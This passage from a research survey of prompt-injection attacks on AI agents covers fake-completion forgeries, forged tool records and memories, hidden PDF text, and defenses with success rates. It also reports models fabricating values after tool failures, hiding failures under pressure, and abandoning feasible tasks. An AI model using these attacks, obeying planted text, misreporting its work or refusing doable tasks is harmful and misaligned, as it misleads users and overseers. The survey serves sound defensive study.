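The criterion about defenses is more important, but the evidence for it is indirect. Chang and colleagues ran 40 attacks from AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, against GPT-5.6 Luna with no added defense, and none succeeded. They then had a model rewrite each case so that the injection stayed on the user's topic, changed only the content of the agent's actions and applied only under a stated condition. Seven of the rewritten attacks succeeded. An agent that resists familiar injections may therefore be vulnerable to ones that blend in with its task. However, the experiment changed three properties at once and didn't test attacks on the stop decision.

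I think false stops deserve their own name as a subclass, because detecting a missing action requires a different kind of check from detecting a bad one. The case for including endless loops in the same subclass is weaker. They also target the stop decision, but they leave extra actions rather than missing ones.

### Hard cases

A web page might contain a plain order to stop working. One of Chang and colleagues' examples comes close. A user asks for a summary of a page, and a line on the page tells the agent to reply with a single word of approval. If the agent obeys, it ends the run without a summary, which counts as a false stop when the paired runs are compared. This is also the most familiar kind of instruction injection. Both labels apply because "false stop" describes the decision that changed, and "instruction injection" describes how the attacker changed it. A defense that reliably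 makes the agent ignore planted orders would work here but wouldn't protect against the courier's lie.

A message that was true when written can be out of date by the time the agent reads it. Suppose the payment provider's page still shows "OK" for a refund that the bank has since reversed, and the agent reports success. This false success belongs in the base rate and is not an attack, since nobody planted the message and the clean run itself fails ($G_0 = 0$). Now suppose the courier copies the same message into the order notes, and the agent would otherwise have seen the current status. The message is now the planted text $x$, although its wording hasn't changed. A filter that reads only the message could not tell the two cases apart, because it would need to know who put the message there and when.

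A genuine confirmation can also belong to a different transaction. The courier's note might give the reference number of a £40 refund that the shop made to another customer. A careful agent looks the number up, finds a real payment in the provider's records and stops. The records are accurate, but the note falsely implies that the payment was for this order, so the premise about false statements has to include false implications. An agent can avoid the mistake by matching the order number as well as the amount.

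A genuine legal hold is a harder case for the definition. Suppose a user asks an agent to send out a document, and the file contains a notice that the document is under a litigation hold. The agent stops if the notice is present and sends the document if it is absent. The hold exists whether or not the agent reads about it, so it is part of $w$, and a run that sends the document breaks the hold. The goal therefore has to mean doing what the user asked within the restrictions that really apply. The run without the notice then has $G_0 = 0$, so the notice prevented a mistake, although someone comparing the two runs carelessly would classify it as an attack.

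Xiao's experiments separate these situations. In one condition, the official records are clean and only an unverified notice mentions a hold, so the agent should go ahead, checking first if necessary. In another, the benchmark stipulates that the hold is real, so the agent should stop. In a third, the attacker has altered the approval records themselves. Xiao counts stopping as correct there, because the agent is responding properly to the records it has. The attacker has changed $w$ as well as adding $x$, so the two runs no longer form a pair. The user is still harmed, but through a failure to secure the records rather than an error in the agent's judgment.

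Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no fixed rule can handle every such case. An agent that ignores all holds mentioned in outside text will ignore real ones, but if it respects them all, anyone who can write to the file can stop it. Their argument is informal and assumes that the agent cannot verify a hold. If the agent can check a trustworthy register of holds, the dilemma mostly goes away.

### A quiz with a hidden question

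The last case involves no false report of progress. *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes an experiment with a school algebra quiz. The control version, a PDF, had five problems, an ungraded example and an optional challenge. A second version looked identical on the page, but the text that software extracts from the file contained several additions. One was a sixth problem, to solve $t^2 - 11t + 24 = 0$. Others asked any AI solver to identify itself and requested a cryptographic signature and a phrase from *The Shining*. The file also stored two of the visible questions in reverse order.

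Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex in a fresh session and asked for the same complete worked answer sheet. With the control version, both assistants solved the five problems and the challenge and added nothing. With the altered version, both also solved the sixth problem, correctly finding $t = 3$ and $t = 8$. Claude noted that this problem wasn't on the printed page and that it had included it for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated notes directed at AI as document content, not instructions, but it still solved the hidden problem. Neither assistant produced the film phrase or the signature, and neither visibly answered the question about its identity.

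Howard acknowledges that one run per assistant in each condition is too few to estimate a failure rate. Still, these results are better evidence of cause than four runs would usually be, because an agent may falsely claim success for many reasons but won't solve that particular equation by chance.

This was not a successful attack on the stop decision under the paired-run definition. The assistants finished the work the user wanted, answered one short extra problem, and then stopped. It is debatable whether they did anything wrong, since the user had asked for a complete answer sheet and both assistants disclosed where the extra problem came from. *On Task, Off Track* (2026), a benchmark of injections that stay close to the user's task, has a strict rule that an output fails if it also performs another independent task, although extra explanation is fine. Whether the answer sheets pass depends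 on whether the sixth problem counts as part of the quiz or as an independent task, which the hidden text had made unclear.

The hidden text changed $\hat{g}_t$, the agent's idea of what the task required, not $\hat{w}_t$, its idea of what it had done. Both assistants recognized and declined the odder requests, but the algebra problem was accepted, presumably because it looked like part of the assignment. One more quadratic takes almost no extra work, but an attacker who can add one requirement may be able to keep adding them, so that the agent never finishes. Hidden text might also shrink the task. If it limited the quiz to the first three questions, an agent could stop early with every answer on its sheet correct. Howard didn't test that version.

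## Injected text that says the user's task is already done

Injected text can mislead an agent about what it has done as well as about what the task requires. The best-known version is fake completion, in which an attacker writes that the original task is finished, usually to introduce a new one. Researchers have used it mainly to test whether a model will take on the new task, so their results are weaker evidence about how agents decide to stop than the name suggests.

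### From a panda poem to forged conversations

In 2023, a developer course that OpenAI helped produce recommended enclosing untrusted text in markers so that a model would process the text without obeying it. Willison (2023), in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*, got past such markers without imitating them. He asked a model to summarize a passage about owls, and at the end of the passage he put a one-line summary of it, followed by a request for a poem about a panda. The model wrote the poem.

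Liu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses*, expressed the trick as a formula. Let $x^t$ be the data that the user wants processed, $s^e$ the attacker's instruction and $x^e$ any data it needs. A plain injection adds the new task to the end of the user's data, which gives $x^t \oplus s^e \oplus x^e$, where $\oplus$ joins two texts. Fake completion inserts a false response, $r$:

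$$\tilde{x} = x^t \oplus r \oplus s^e \oplus x^e.$$

An attacker who can guess the user's task can write an $r$ that fits it, such as a short summary for a summarization task. Otherwise, the attacker can use a generic response. Liu and colleagues used "Answer: task complete". They tested GPT-4 on seven language tasks, including spam detection and summarization, pairing each as the user's task with each as the attacker's. GPT-4's average score on the attacker's task was 0.62 with the plain injection and 0.70 with fake completion. The two attacks differ only in $r$, so the false response added 0.08. An order to ignore earlier instructions added 0.03.

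*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a defense against prompt injection, tests "completion attacks", which also imitate the layout of the conversation. Many applications put one heading before the instruction, another before the data and a third before the model's reply. The attacker writes a false reply under a forged reply heading, then a new instruction under a forged instruction heading. The paper tests forged headings that are identical to the application's own, near copies and unrelated ones.

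*Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extends the fake completion to multiple turns. It adds a harmless question and its answer before the attacker's request, so that the user's task seems to lie several exchanges back. *Defense Against Prompt Injection Attack by Leveraging Attack Techniques* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2024) tests simpler fake completions on several models, including GPT-4o.

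| Test | Model | Plain injection | Fake completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-4 | 0.62 (average score) | 0.70 (average score) |
| Chen, Piet and colleagues | Llama 7B | 6% | 29% with unrelated headings, 96% with the application's own |
| Chen, Piet and colleagues | Mistral 7B | 5% | 71% with unrelated headings, 96% with the application's own |
| Chen, Li and colleagues | GPT-4o | 65.9% | 100% |
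| Wang, Chen and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | 71.4% | 95.0%, or 89.8% for the multi-turn version |
| Wang, Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | 14.1% | 11.5%, or 4.9% for the multi-turn version |

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the success rates are mostly of historical interest. The two rows for GPT-4o are still instructive, because fake completion raised the attack's success rate to 100% in one test and slightly lowered it in the other. The teams used different versions of the model and different tasks, and neither isolated the cause. The drop from 14.1% to 11.5% could be chance, but the drop to 4.9% is too large to be. A longer forgery may be easier for a model to recognize.

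### Why a forged ending can work

Suppose the courier from the earlier example writes a fake completion into the shop's order notes, hoping to get the shop's customer list. The attack has three steps.

1. The note contains a closing message in the agent's own style, which says that the refund has gone through and the customer knows about it.
2. The agent treats the exchange with the employee as over, so the refund request now looks like history.
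3. The note continues with a request for the customer list, in the style of a new message from the employee. It is the only request that still seems to need an answer, so the agent answers it.

Results from Chen, Piet and colleagues support the idea that the model mistakes the note for part of the conversation. On Llama, the attack's success rate rose from 29% to 96% when the forged headings matched the application's own instead of being unrelated. The rate fell to 71% when the researchers also added an order to ignore earlier instructions. That order is redundant if the model already treats the old task as finished, but this version also added blank lines, which may have had some effect.

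Ye and colleagues offer an explanation of why a model would believe the forgery. Their probes showed that models identify the source of a text more by its style than by its tag. The tag for a model's own replies marks text that it can trust and continue from, and the tag for tool results marks information that it should use but never obey. If style outweighs the tag, the model will trust a forged reply as it trusts its own words, and will treat a forged request as the user's. In four open-weight models, the probes gave text in the style of a user's message an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, even when it was tagged as a tool result.

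In their main experiment, the researchers forged the model's private reasoning. An agent had to summarize a web page that contained a command to upload a secret file. The command alone rarely worked, but adding forged reasoning in favor of obeying it raised the success rate to 56–70%, depending on the model. In a related test on harmful requests, absurd reasons worked almost as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Keeping the same argument but changing the style of the forged reasoning cut the success rate from 61% to 10%. Evidently, the models didn't check the argument when they treated the reasoning as their own.

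If the same is true of forged replies, it would explain how "Answer: task complete" can work even though it doesn't answer anything. A model that mistakes those words for its own earlier reply may not check them. This is an extrapolation, because Ye and colleagues didn't test fake completions. They also probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters and left open whether role confusion explains other kinds of injection.

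The term "fake completion" covers two different constructions, so one explanation may not fit every case. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a taxonomy of how attackers build injections, classes a forged end to the assistant's reply as structural spoofing, along with invented conversation turns and counterfeit tool results. It classes a false claim about the world in ordinary prose as social engineering, because the claim gives the model a reason to comply and doesn't disguise where the text came from. *PVDetector* (2026) uses a fake completion of this second kind against a recipe assistant. The planted text states that the assistant's mission is over and its restrictions no longer apply, and it contains no forged reply.

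Plain statements may now be a greater concern than forged headings. Wang, Chen and colleagues ran six attacks against GPT-4o. The most effective, with a 35.9% success rate, used knowledge of the user's task to make the new request seem relevant. Their printed example falsely tells the model that the user has abandoned the task, which requires no forged headings. The attack also included other wordings, such as a request to do something besides the user's task, so the claim of abandonment can't explain all of its success.

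Attackers still use both approaches. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives a model a list of strategies for writing attacks, one of which is to make the agent believe that the user's task is complete or irrelevant. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) analyzes a large public competition in which forged reasoning had the highest success rate of 27 strategies. GPT and Claude models were also more susceptible to fake syntax and delimiters. Contestants combined about four strategies per attempt, so these rankings can't isolate the effect of any single strategy.

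### A test on a full agent

Tencent Zhuque Lab's *A.I.G Red Team's DeepSeek Harness test* (2026) used a complete agent loop, whereas most of the tests in the table used a single exchange with a model. DeepSeek Harness is open-source software for running agents and is still in preview. The lab ran it with one model, deepseek-v4-flash, and no added defenses. The tools for sending emails, moving money and running commands were simulated and only recorded each call.

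The lab built 1,120 cases by combining 16 kinds of carrier (such as web pages, emails and calendar entries), two formats (plain text or a real file) and 35 attacker goals. It ran each case with 13 ways of presenting the attacker's request, for 14,560 runs in total. As scored by an LLM judge, fake completion succeeded in 17.0% of the plain-text runs and 15.5% of the file runs, compared with 5.7% and 5.5% for the plain injection. A separate rule-based check gave similar figures.

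The judge's overall results depended heavily on the attacker's goal. Three of the 35 goals only required the model to produce a certain output, and these succeeded 35.7% of the time across all methods. The other 32 required a tool call and succeeded 2.5% of the time. The lab doesn't give this breakdown for fake completion, but the experiment's design allows a rough lower bound, assuming that the 17.0% counts only full successes. Each method had 560 plain-text runs, of which 48 had output goals. Fake completion succeeded in about 95 runs, so even if all 48 output runs succeeded, about 47 of the other 512 (9%) must have ended in the tool call that the attacker wanted. The plain injection's 32 successes could all have been in runs with output goals.

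It is less clear what the agent was led to believe, because the lab reports one figure for two kinds of fake completion. By the lab's description, some present the attacker's request as a follow-up to a finished process. This implies that the user's task is complete, which would change the agent's estimate of what it has done ($\hat{w}_t$). Others present the request as the last step of the existing task. This implies that the task is still open and longer than the user said, which would change the agent's idea of what the task requires ($\hat{g}_t$). In one of the lab's cases, the agent had to summarize quarterly updates from a web page that described some file operations as follow-up steps, and it called the simulated command tool to carry them out.

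Tencent Zhuque Lab advises developers to keep the task's status, approvals and next steps in a trusted context, and not to let the agent take them directly from tool output. In the refund task, the shop's software could keep a list of steps that the courier can't edit, and tick off the refund only after a call to the payment provider. The lab tested only the unprotected agent, so it has no figures on how much this would help. The agent would still read the courier's note, so the list helps only if it overrides the note when the two disagree.

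### What the success rates leave out

These tests score whether the model carried out the new request, not whether it believed the old task was finished or dropped that task. After reading the courier's fake completion, the agent could make the refund, send the customer list, do both or do neither. The tests count the attack as successful if the agent sends the list and as failed otherwise. An agent that believes the note, declines to send the list and stops without making the refund would therefore count as having resisted the attack, although this is a false stop. If it also tells the employee that the refund went through, that is a false success.

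Models that follow an injected instruction don't always drop the user's task. Chen, Piet and colleagues count an attack as successful whether or not the model also follows the original instruction. Chen, Li and colleagues note that models usually carry out both instructions after a plain injection, and sometimes do so after a fake completion. An attacker may prefer this, because a user who gets the expected result has less reason to be suspicious. Chang and colleagues classify six documented attacks on real products, and in three of them the attacker meant the user's task to succeed. In one of those three, Microsoft's Copilot finished a summary and asked whether it was helpful, and the user's answer caused it to store a malicious instruction in its memory.

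A model that drops the old task may be responding to the latest request rather than judging the old task finished. An experiment could separate these explanations by leaving out the new request, so that the model reads only $x^t \oplus r$, and comparing each run with a clean run of the same task. If the false response works by making the exchange look complete, some agents should stop early. If it works mainly by setting up a new request, it should have little effect on its own. None of these studies ran that comparison. Wang, Chen and colleagues used AgentDojo, which scores the user's task during an attack, but they ran their completion attacks on a different benchmark, which checks only for the answer to the attacker's request.

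### Using the same trick as a defense

Chen, Li and colleagues also used fake completion as a defense. After the untrusted data, their software adds a fabricated reply ("OK") and repeats the user's original instruction. Any request planted in the data then appears to have been answered, leaving only the user's request open. A stronger version uses the model's own conversation format. The software adds a fabricated assistant message that reports an attempted injection, whether or not there was one, and asks which instruction to trust. It then adds a fabricated user message confirming the original instruction.

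The researchers tested this on 2,000 questions, with malicious instructions planted in the documents the model used to answer them. Against Qwen2 7B, fake completion succeeded every time without a defense and 34.2% of the time when the software only repeated the instruction with a reminder. When the software also added the fabricated reply, the attack succeeded 0.45% of the time. The simple defense didn't reduce accuracy on clean questions for any of the three models tested. In a separate test, attackers who knew the exact conversation format still succeeded against it in 30% to 50% of attempts. The stronger version reduced that to between 2% and 17%.

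These tests involved single answers, and the defense might cause trouble in an agent loop. If the software repeated the instruction after every tool result, an agent that had just refunded the customer might mistake the repetition for a new request and pay twice. The defense also targets planted requests more than false facts. Repeating "refund the customer" doesn't remove the courier's claim that the shop has already done so.

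## Forged evidence that a step has succeeded

A fake completion usually leads up to a new request, but an attacker can also leave out the request and supply only a false fact for the agent to use in its existing task. In the refund task, the courier could forge a reply from the payment provider, a record of a refund call that the agent never made, or a stored note that the shop has already dealt with the order. Each forgery changes the agent's estimate of the state of the world, $\hat{w}_t$, which the agent uses to judge whether the refund is done.

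Accepting a false fact partway through a task and falsely claiming success at the end are separate errors. An agent may accept a forged refund confirmation but still check the ledger before it reports. It may also report success after it has correctly identified that the refund failed. Most experiments measure only one of these errors.

### How planted text passes for a record

Tools usually return data in a structured format such as JSON, which puts names and text values in quotation marks and encloses each record in curly braces. These marks, called delimiters, separate one piece of data from the next, and so also separate trusted data from untrusted data. In an email record, for example, they separate the sender's address from the body. Choi and colleagues, who formalized data injection, describe an attacker who writes text in the body that resembles the end of one record and the start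 of another. The model then treats the second record as data from the email service.

Suppose the courier can write only in the notes field of the shop's order record. There, the courier could forge a field that adds a payment status to the order, or a record that adds a £40 refund to a list of payments. The most ambitious forgery imitates a whole tool call, including the request to the payment provider and the reply. The agent then seems to have made the refund one step earlier, so it moves on to the confirmation email.

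A JSON parser would not make this mistake, because it follows exact rules. The tool marks any quotation mark inside the courier's note as plain text, so the parser reads the whole note as a single value. SQL injection targets a parser of this kind, so the injected characters must match the database's syntax exactly. A language model only estimates where the boundaries are, so an inexact copy of the syntax can work too.

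Choi and colleagues tested this on six models from late 2025, using 157 cases built from emails, calendar entries, GitHub comments, web pages and similar data. The model had to answer a question about the data, such as who wrote the first comment. The attack succeeded if the answer contained the attacker's version.

| Model | Success on JSON data | Success on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
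| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

On JSON data, the exact punctuation hardly mattered. With GPT-5.2, the attack's success rate stayed between 35.8% and 43.3% when the attacker replaced the real delimiters with curly quotation marks, parentheses or dollar signs. Completeness mattered more, since a forged record with all the expected parts succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of attempts, depending on the model, while a few loose fields succeeded in 11.8% to 20.0%. This fits the finding by Ye and colleagues that models infer a text's source more from its style than from its tag.

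Web agents don't neutralize delimiters in the text they read, so an attacker can copy the real ones into a web page. The exact copy worked on GPT-5.2 in every attempt, and inexact copies worked in 20.0% to 53.3% of attempts.

### Forged origins and forged tool calls in real products

Choi and colleagues also attacked commercial agents. In one attack, a product review contained a fake "read more" button labeled with the number that the agent's software had assigned to the real "buy now" button. Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser were asked only to summarize the reviews, but all three clicked the fake button and bought the product. ChatGPT Atlas resisted the attack because it numbers page elements at random, so the attacker couldn't predict which number to use.

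Another attack forged the origin of a message. A user asked a coding agent to apply the fix that a project's maintainer had recommended on GitHub. The attacker, an ordinary GitHub user, posted a comment written to look like a second comment from the maintainer. Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI all ran the attacker's command.

The attack closest to a forged success makes an agent merge code it has not reviewed. The user asks the agent to review a proposed change and merge it if it looks good. The agent first reads the attacker's description of the change, which contains a forged tool call that makes it look as if the agent has already fetched the code and found a harmless edit. The agent reviews the harmless edit, then merges the real change, which is malicious. The same three coding agents were vulnerable to this attack.

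All three ask the user for approval before they run a command, but this gave little protection. For the merge, the approval prompt in Claude Code showed the command but not what the agent had reviewed. For the forged maintainer, the prompt described the command as the maintainer's suggestion. The user therefore receives the attacker's account of the step in the agent's words, much as the LLM judges discussed earlier received the agent's account of its own work.

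Forging a tool call is harder than forging a comment because the format is harder to learn. Anyone can see how GitHub's tools lay out comments, but the model provider's servers assemble the tool-call records, so Choi and colleagues had to get the models to reveal that format, which doesn't always work. They demonstrated the forged review on each product but didn't report a success rate. The percentages in the table above come from questions about details such as senders, dates and identifiers, so they don't measure how often an agent would skip a refund because a forged tool call made it look as if the refund had already gone through.

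### What existing defenses caught

Choi and colleagues measured the attack inside an agent loop by running GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo with 108 new data injections. The benchmark's 935 instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time without any added defense, while the data injections succeeded 49.1% of the time. The two sets have different goals and were written by different people, which may account for some of the gap, but it is too large for those differences to explain fully. Training a model to ignore injected instructions evidently does little to protect it from injected data.

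| Defense | How it works | Success of data injections |
|---|---|---|
| None added | The model relies on its own training | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier screens incoming text for planted orders | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A model compares the agent's actions with the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent plans first, and separate agents carry out the steps | 40.7% |
| Randomization | The software adds random characters to field names | 28.7% |
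| CaMeL, no policy | A model without tools reads the untrusted text | 25.0% |
| CaMeL, normal | The software also tracks where each value came from | 23.1% |
| Progent | Written policies restrict what each tool may do | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | The software also tracks indirect influence | 0% |

The classifier flagged 326 of the instruction injections and none of the data injections, which contain no instructions to detect. AlignmentCheck referred 14 of the 108 data injections to a human but gave the right reason for only one. It checks for actions that depart from the user's request, but an agent given false data is still trying to do what the user asked.

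Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent completed only 36.5% of ordinary tasks with it, compared with 86.5% without it. A bug dropped the labels from some untrusted values, so the normal version of CaMeL did worse than it should have.

Randomization kept most of the agent's usefulness (83.3%). It stops an attacker from imitating a particular field, since the forged field lacks the random characters. The attacks that still worked added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a transaction history. In the refund task, an attacker could similarly add a forged £40 refund to a list of payments, and an agent checking whether the shop has already paid the customer might count it as real.

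### A stored note that the check has passed

Some agents keep a memory between tasks, including logs of what they decided and why, so an agent that has already validated a data source needn't do it again. In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) exploited this by writing false entries into the memory of an agent that imports patient records into a clinical database. The entries stated that an earlier stage had validated the records and that another check was unnecessary. Further entries cited the first ones as precedent, so that skipping the check looked like settled practice.

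The researchers counted an attack as successful only if, on the same task, the agent acted carefully with an empty memory but took the attacker's chosen action with the forged entries. This criterion is close to the paired-run definition of an attack on the stop decision. The records agent skipped validation in all 50 trials with each of three models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.3 70B. The attack was weaker on two other agents, both running on GPT-4o mini. A question-answering agent skipped its lookups in 52% of trials, and a shopping agent skipped its product comparison in 48%.

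Karamchandani and colleagues think the difference comes from what else each agent could see. The question-answering agent had two retrieved passages, and the shopping agent had three product listings. The records agent had to choose between importing with and without validation, and nothing in its context contradicted the forged history. An agent handling a refund is in a situation more like the records agent's, unless it opens the payment ledger.

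These results call for some caution because all three models date from 2024 and the comparison runs used an empty memory. Part of the effect might therefore come from having any history of smooth imports, whether forged or genuine. The attacker also needs far more access than the courier has, since the forged entries carried labels marking them as the agent's own verified work. A compromised plugin, a memory shared by several users or a dishonest employee could provide that access. Karamchandani and colleagues also cite SpAIware, an earlier attack in which planted text led ChatGPT to save an attacker's entries in its memory.

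Their defense, SENTINEL, illustrates how hard it is to recognize such a note by reading it. Its main component scores each new entry as

$$F = \sum_{i=1}^{5} w_i s_i,$$

where each signal $s_i$ runs from 0 to 1 and each weight $w_i$ is 0.2, and rejects the entry if $F$ exceeds 0.5. The signals are a mismatch between content and stated source, a claim to more precedents than the memory holds, a high density of stock phrases, an implausibly perfect record, and a stock opening. SENTINEL cut the attack's success rate to 0% on the records and shopping agents and 6% on the question-answering agent, and it rejected none of 326 genuine entries.

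Of SENTINEL's signals, only the count of precedents checks a claim in the entry against a fact, and it can add at most 0.2 to the score, which is too little to reject an entry by itself. The other signals depend on wording and labels, and the researchers based the list of suspicious phrases on their own attack's templates. In their tests, SENTINEL gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased the entries.

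A genuine sign-off can also be wrong. *Agent Refactor Reporting*, a study from assay, a framework for experiments on agents, gave agents a finished reorganization of some code, with one behavioral check missing, and the log of the session that had supposedly signed it off. When the code had only been moved, so the log showed the old and new versions side by side, the agents restored the check in all 36 sessions. After a real rewrite of 2,782 lines, they restored it in 8 of 74. The study doesn't isolate the effect of the sign-off, and the larger rewrite is a harder job. But the 36 successes show that agents can notice a gap despite a record of completed work when the evidence is easy to compare.

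### How much a bare "ok" counts

A forged success message is worth the effort only if agents give such messages a lot of weight. How much weight one deserves depends on how often it appears when the step has failed:

$$\frac{P(\text{done} \mid \text{ok})}{P(\text{not done} \mid \text{ok})} = \frac{P(\text{done})}{P(\text{not done})} \times \frac{P(\text{ok} \mid \text{done})}{P(\text{ok} \mid \text{not done})}.$$

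If the payment provider returns "ok" for nearly all successful refunds but only 1 in 100 failed ones, the message multiplies the odds of success by nearly 100. If the courier can produce the same message whenever he likes, it is about as likely to appear after a failed refund as after a successful one, so it should not change the odds.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, tested what Gemini 2.5 Flash does when a tool returns nothing usable. The experiment used no injected text. The model had to look up an exact value, such as an account balance, with a tool that always failed. The tool either reported an error or returned the status "ok" with a value that was missing, unreadable, out of date or blacked out. The researchers counted an answer as dishonest if the model presented an unsupported value or gave a false reason for having none.

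| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| Error: server failure or timeout | 0% |
| "ok", data cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "ok", no data | 8.1% |
| "ok", required field missing | 14.0% |
| "ok", data out of date | 18.6% |
| "ok", value corrupted | 23.3% |
| "ok", value replaced by a redaction mark | 45.3% |

The first row combines two kinds of error and covers 172 questions, while each of the other rows covers 86. The prompt instructed the model to base its answer on the tool's result. The researchers' 45.3% fabrication rate includes both invented values and cases where a model repeats a redaction mark or a garbled string as if it were the answer.

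Sethi and colleagues conclude that the rate depends almost entirely on whether the tool signals the failure. The rate is 0% when the tool returns an error and higher in every other row, which supports their conclusion, but the rows differ in more than status. No condition pairs the same contents with "ok" in one run and "error" in another. The closest comparison is between an error (0%) and an "ok" with no data (8.1%). Most of the rise to 45.3% comes from having something where the answer should be. An attacker could exploit this by putting a plausible value there.

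An added instruction to state, before answering, whether the retrieval had worked reduced the overall rate from 14.1% to 0.9%. Instructions to verify the result, without a named way to report failure, left the rate at 4.5% to 6.5%. But the benchmark contains only failed calls, so a model that always declared failure would get a perfect score. The instruction also has the model report whether the tool returned a usable value, and with a well-made forgery the model could truthfully say that it did.

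*ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies wrong values that look right. Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets anyone publish a tool server. A server can behave well until people trust it, then change its responses without changing its description. The researchers gave an agent 16 tasks that used four such servers, and repeated each call on a genuine copy of the server to check whether the agent had received a wrong value. The altered servers corrupted 93 of 1,476 calls, putting at least one wrong value into 15 of the 16 tasks.

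The benchmark's measure of task success stayed at 100%, the same as with honest servers, and an LLM judge's ratings of completion didn't fall either. The wrong values didn't keep the agent from finishing, and the score reflects whether the work looks complete. The servers supplied false facts within a task but didn't forge any message that a step had succeeded, and a wrong value in one call doesn't prove that the final answer was wrong. Still, a company could watch its agents' completion rates and see no sign of the attack.

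The defense, ProbeID, records a tool's outputs for a set of test inputs when the company first approves it, then later sends the same inputs again and compares the results. It reduced the number of affected tasks from 15 to 9. The remaining nine involved two tools whose test inputs never triggered the changed behavior. The method also needs test calls that are safe to repeat, so it can't test a live refund tool by making refunds. Because it checks only the server, it would also miss false information that a courier enters into a legitimate server's data.

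### False final reports

In the reverse case, the agent has the facts and misreports them. *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,532 pairs of tasks to test when agents do this. In the tool-use tasks, a tool can fail with an explicit error message, and the agent then has to write a report. The two versions of each task are the same except for a passage that adds pressure, a reward, an opportunity to deceive or a conflict between goals. A judge model, Claude Fable 5, decided whether the agent had misrepresented what it knew.

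In one task, an agent must download the documents that confirm an aircraft's maintenance release, but the web address returns a "not found" error. In the neutral version, the agent must report the status of the evidence for a routine review. In the other version, it is told that users can't view the files and that it should just give the download location. An honest agent can still report that the download failed and mark the release as unverified.

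Across nine models, the average deception rate in the tool-use tasks rose from 9.8% in the neutral version to 51.3% with the added passage. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 2.2% to 36.8%, and DeepSeek V4-Pro from 23.8% to 80.6%. Even the neutral rates are higher than the 0% that Sethi and colleagues found after explicit errors. The two studies tested different models and used different tasks, with agents submitting a formal status report in DECEPEVAL and a single value in the other benchmark. Neither study shows which of these differences matters.

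The added passage in the aircraft task is in the task instructions, where an agent expects to find its user's wishes, rather than in a web page or tool result, so these rates don't measure indirect prompt injection. They suggest what could happen if a model mistook an attacker's text for the user's. Models often don't make that mistake. For example, AgentDojo's instruction injections succeeded against GPT-5.2 only 0.2% of the time. Adding more inducements also didn't always increase deception. When the researchers combined all four kinds for Claude Opus 5, deception fell from 58.7% with a reward alone to 19.3%, and refusals rose from 24.2% to 57.0%.

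In *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (2026), the engineer Vladimir Mikhalev built a small online shop and an agent that summarizes the shop's failed software tests for a team. Mikhalev planted instructions for the agent in outside data, a customer's delivery note. The note was too long for the page, so a test failed. Cypress, the testing tool, prints the text it expected and the text it found, so its error message quoted the whole note. The note described the failure as a known flake, meaning a test that fails at random, and contained instructions to leave the failure out of the summary, send the details to an outside address, call two tools, and open the summary with an alert to the whole channel and a link carrying the run's data.

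One of three open models acted on the note in 156 of 165 triages, and the other two did so in 12 and 9. Restrictions outside the model stopped every attempt. The count of 156 covers the note as a whole, so it doesn't show how often the model called the failure a flake or tried to hide it. The note also combines a false claim with several orders, so the result can't show whether the false claim would have worked alone.

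The two models that mostly resisted still copied the note into nearly every summary they wrote. A person reading a summary would probably recognize the note as odd. But if an agent reads the summaries to decide whether a release can go ahead, it sees the customer's claim in a report written by another agent, with fewer signs that the claim came from a customer.

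## False warnings and missing answers that make an agent give up

Forged evidence of success leads an agent to report work it never did. An attacker can also stop the work by giving the agent a reason to report that the task can't be done. In the refund task, the courier's note does this by citing a fraud investigation that doesn't exist. The agent accurately reports what it did, and caution during a fraud investigation looks like good judgment, so the employee has little reason to question the report. The agent's error is over-abstention, which means withholding a legitimate action because of a risk that doesn't exist.

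### One sentence in a prompt

Agents gave up on feasible tasks even when no one attacked them. For *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) built working copies of a shop, a forum and other websites, and wrote 812 tasks for agents to do on them. A few tasks were impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish, so the prompt told the agent to stop if it believed a task was impossible. GPT-4 then wrongly declared 54.9% of the feasible tasks impossible. The researchers also tested the same prompt without that instruction.

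| GPT-4 on WebArena | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible tasks completed | 8.63% | 13.02% |
| Impossible tasks recognized | 77.78% | 44.44% |
| All tasks | 11.70% | 14.41% |

The percentages imply 776 feasible tasks and 36 impossible ones. On that split, the instruction made GPT-4 complete 34 fewer feasible tasks and recognize 12 more impossible ones. GPT-4 abandoned more than 400 feasible tasks, but the 2023 version would have failed most of them anyway, so the loss was comparatively small. A more capable agent that gave up as often would miss many more tasks it could have completed.

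In *CURA* (2026), a system for agents that operate computers, the planning model may flag a task as possibly infeasible but must still write a plan. The agent confirms that the task is infeasible only if a real attempt can't succeed. This should help against a web page that falsely calls a task impossible. It doesn't help with the courier's note, which implies that a refund would be wrong, because attempting the refund would pay out the money.

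### Documents that block an answer

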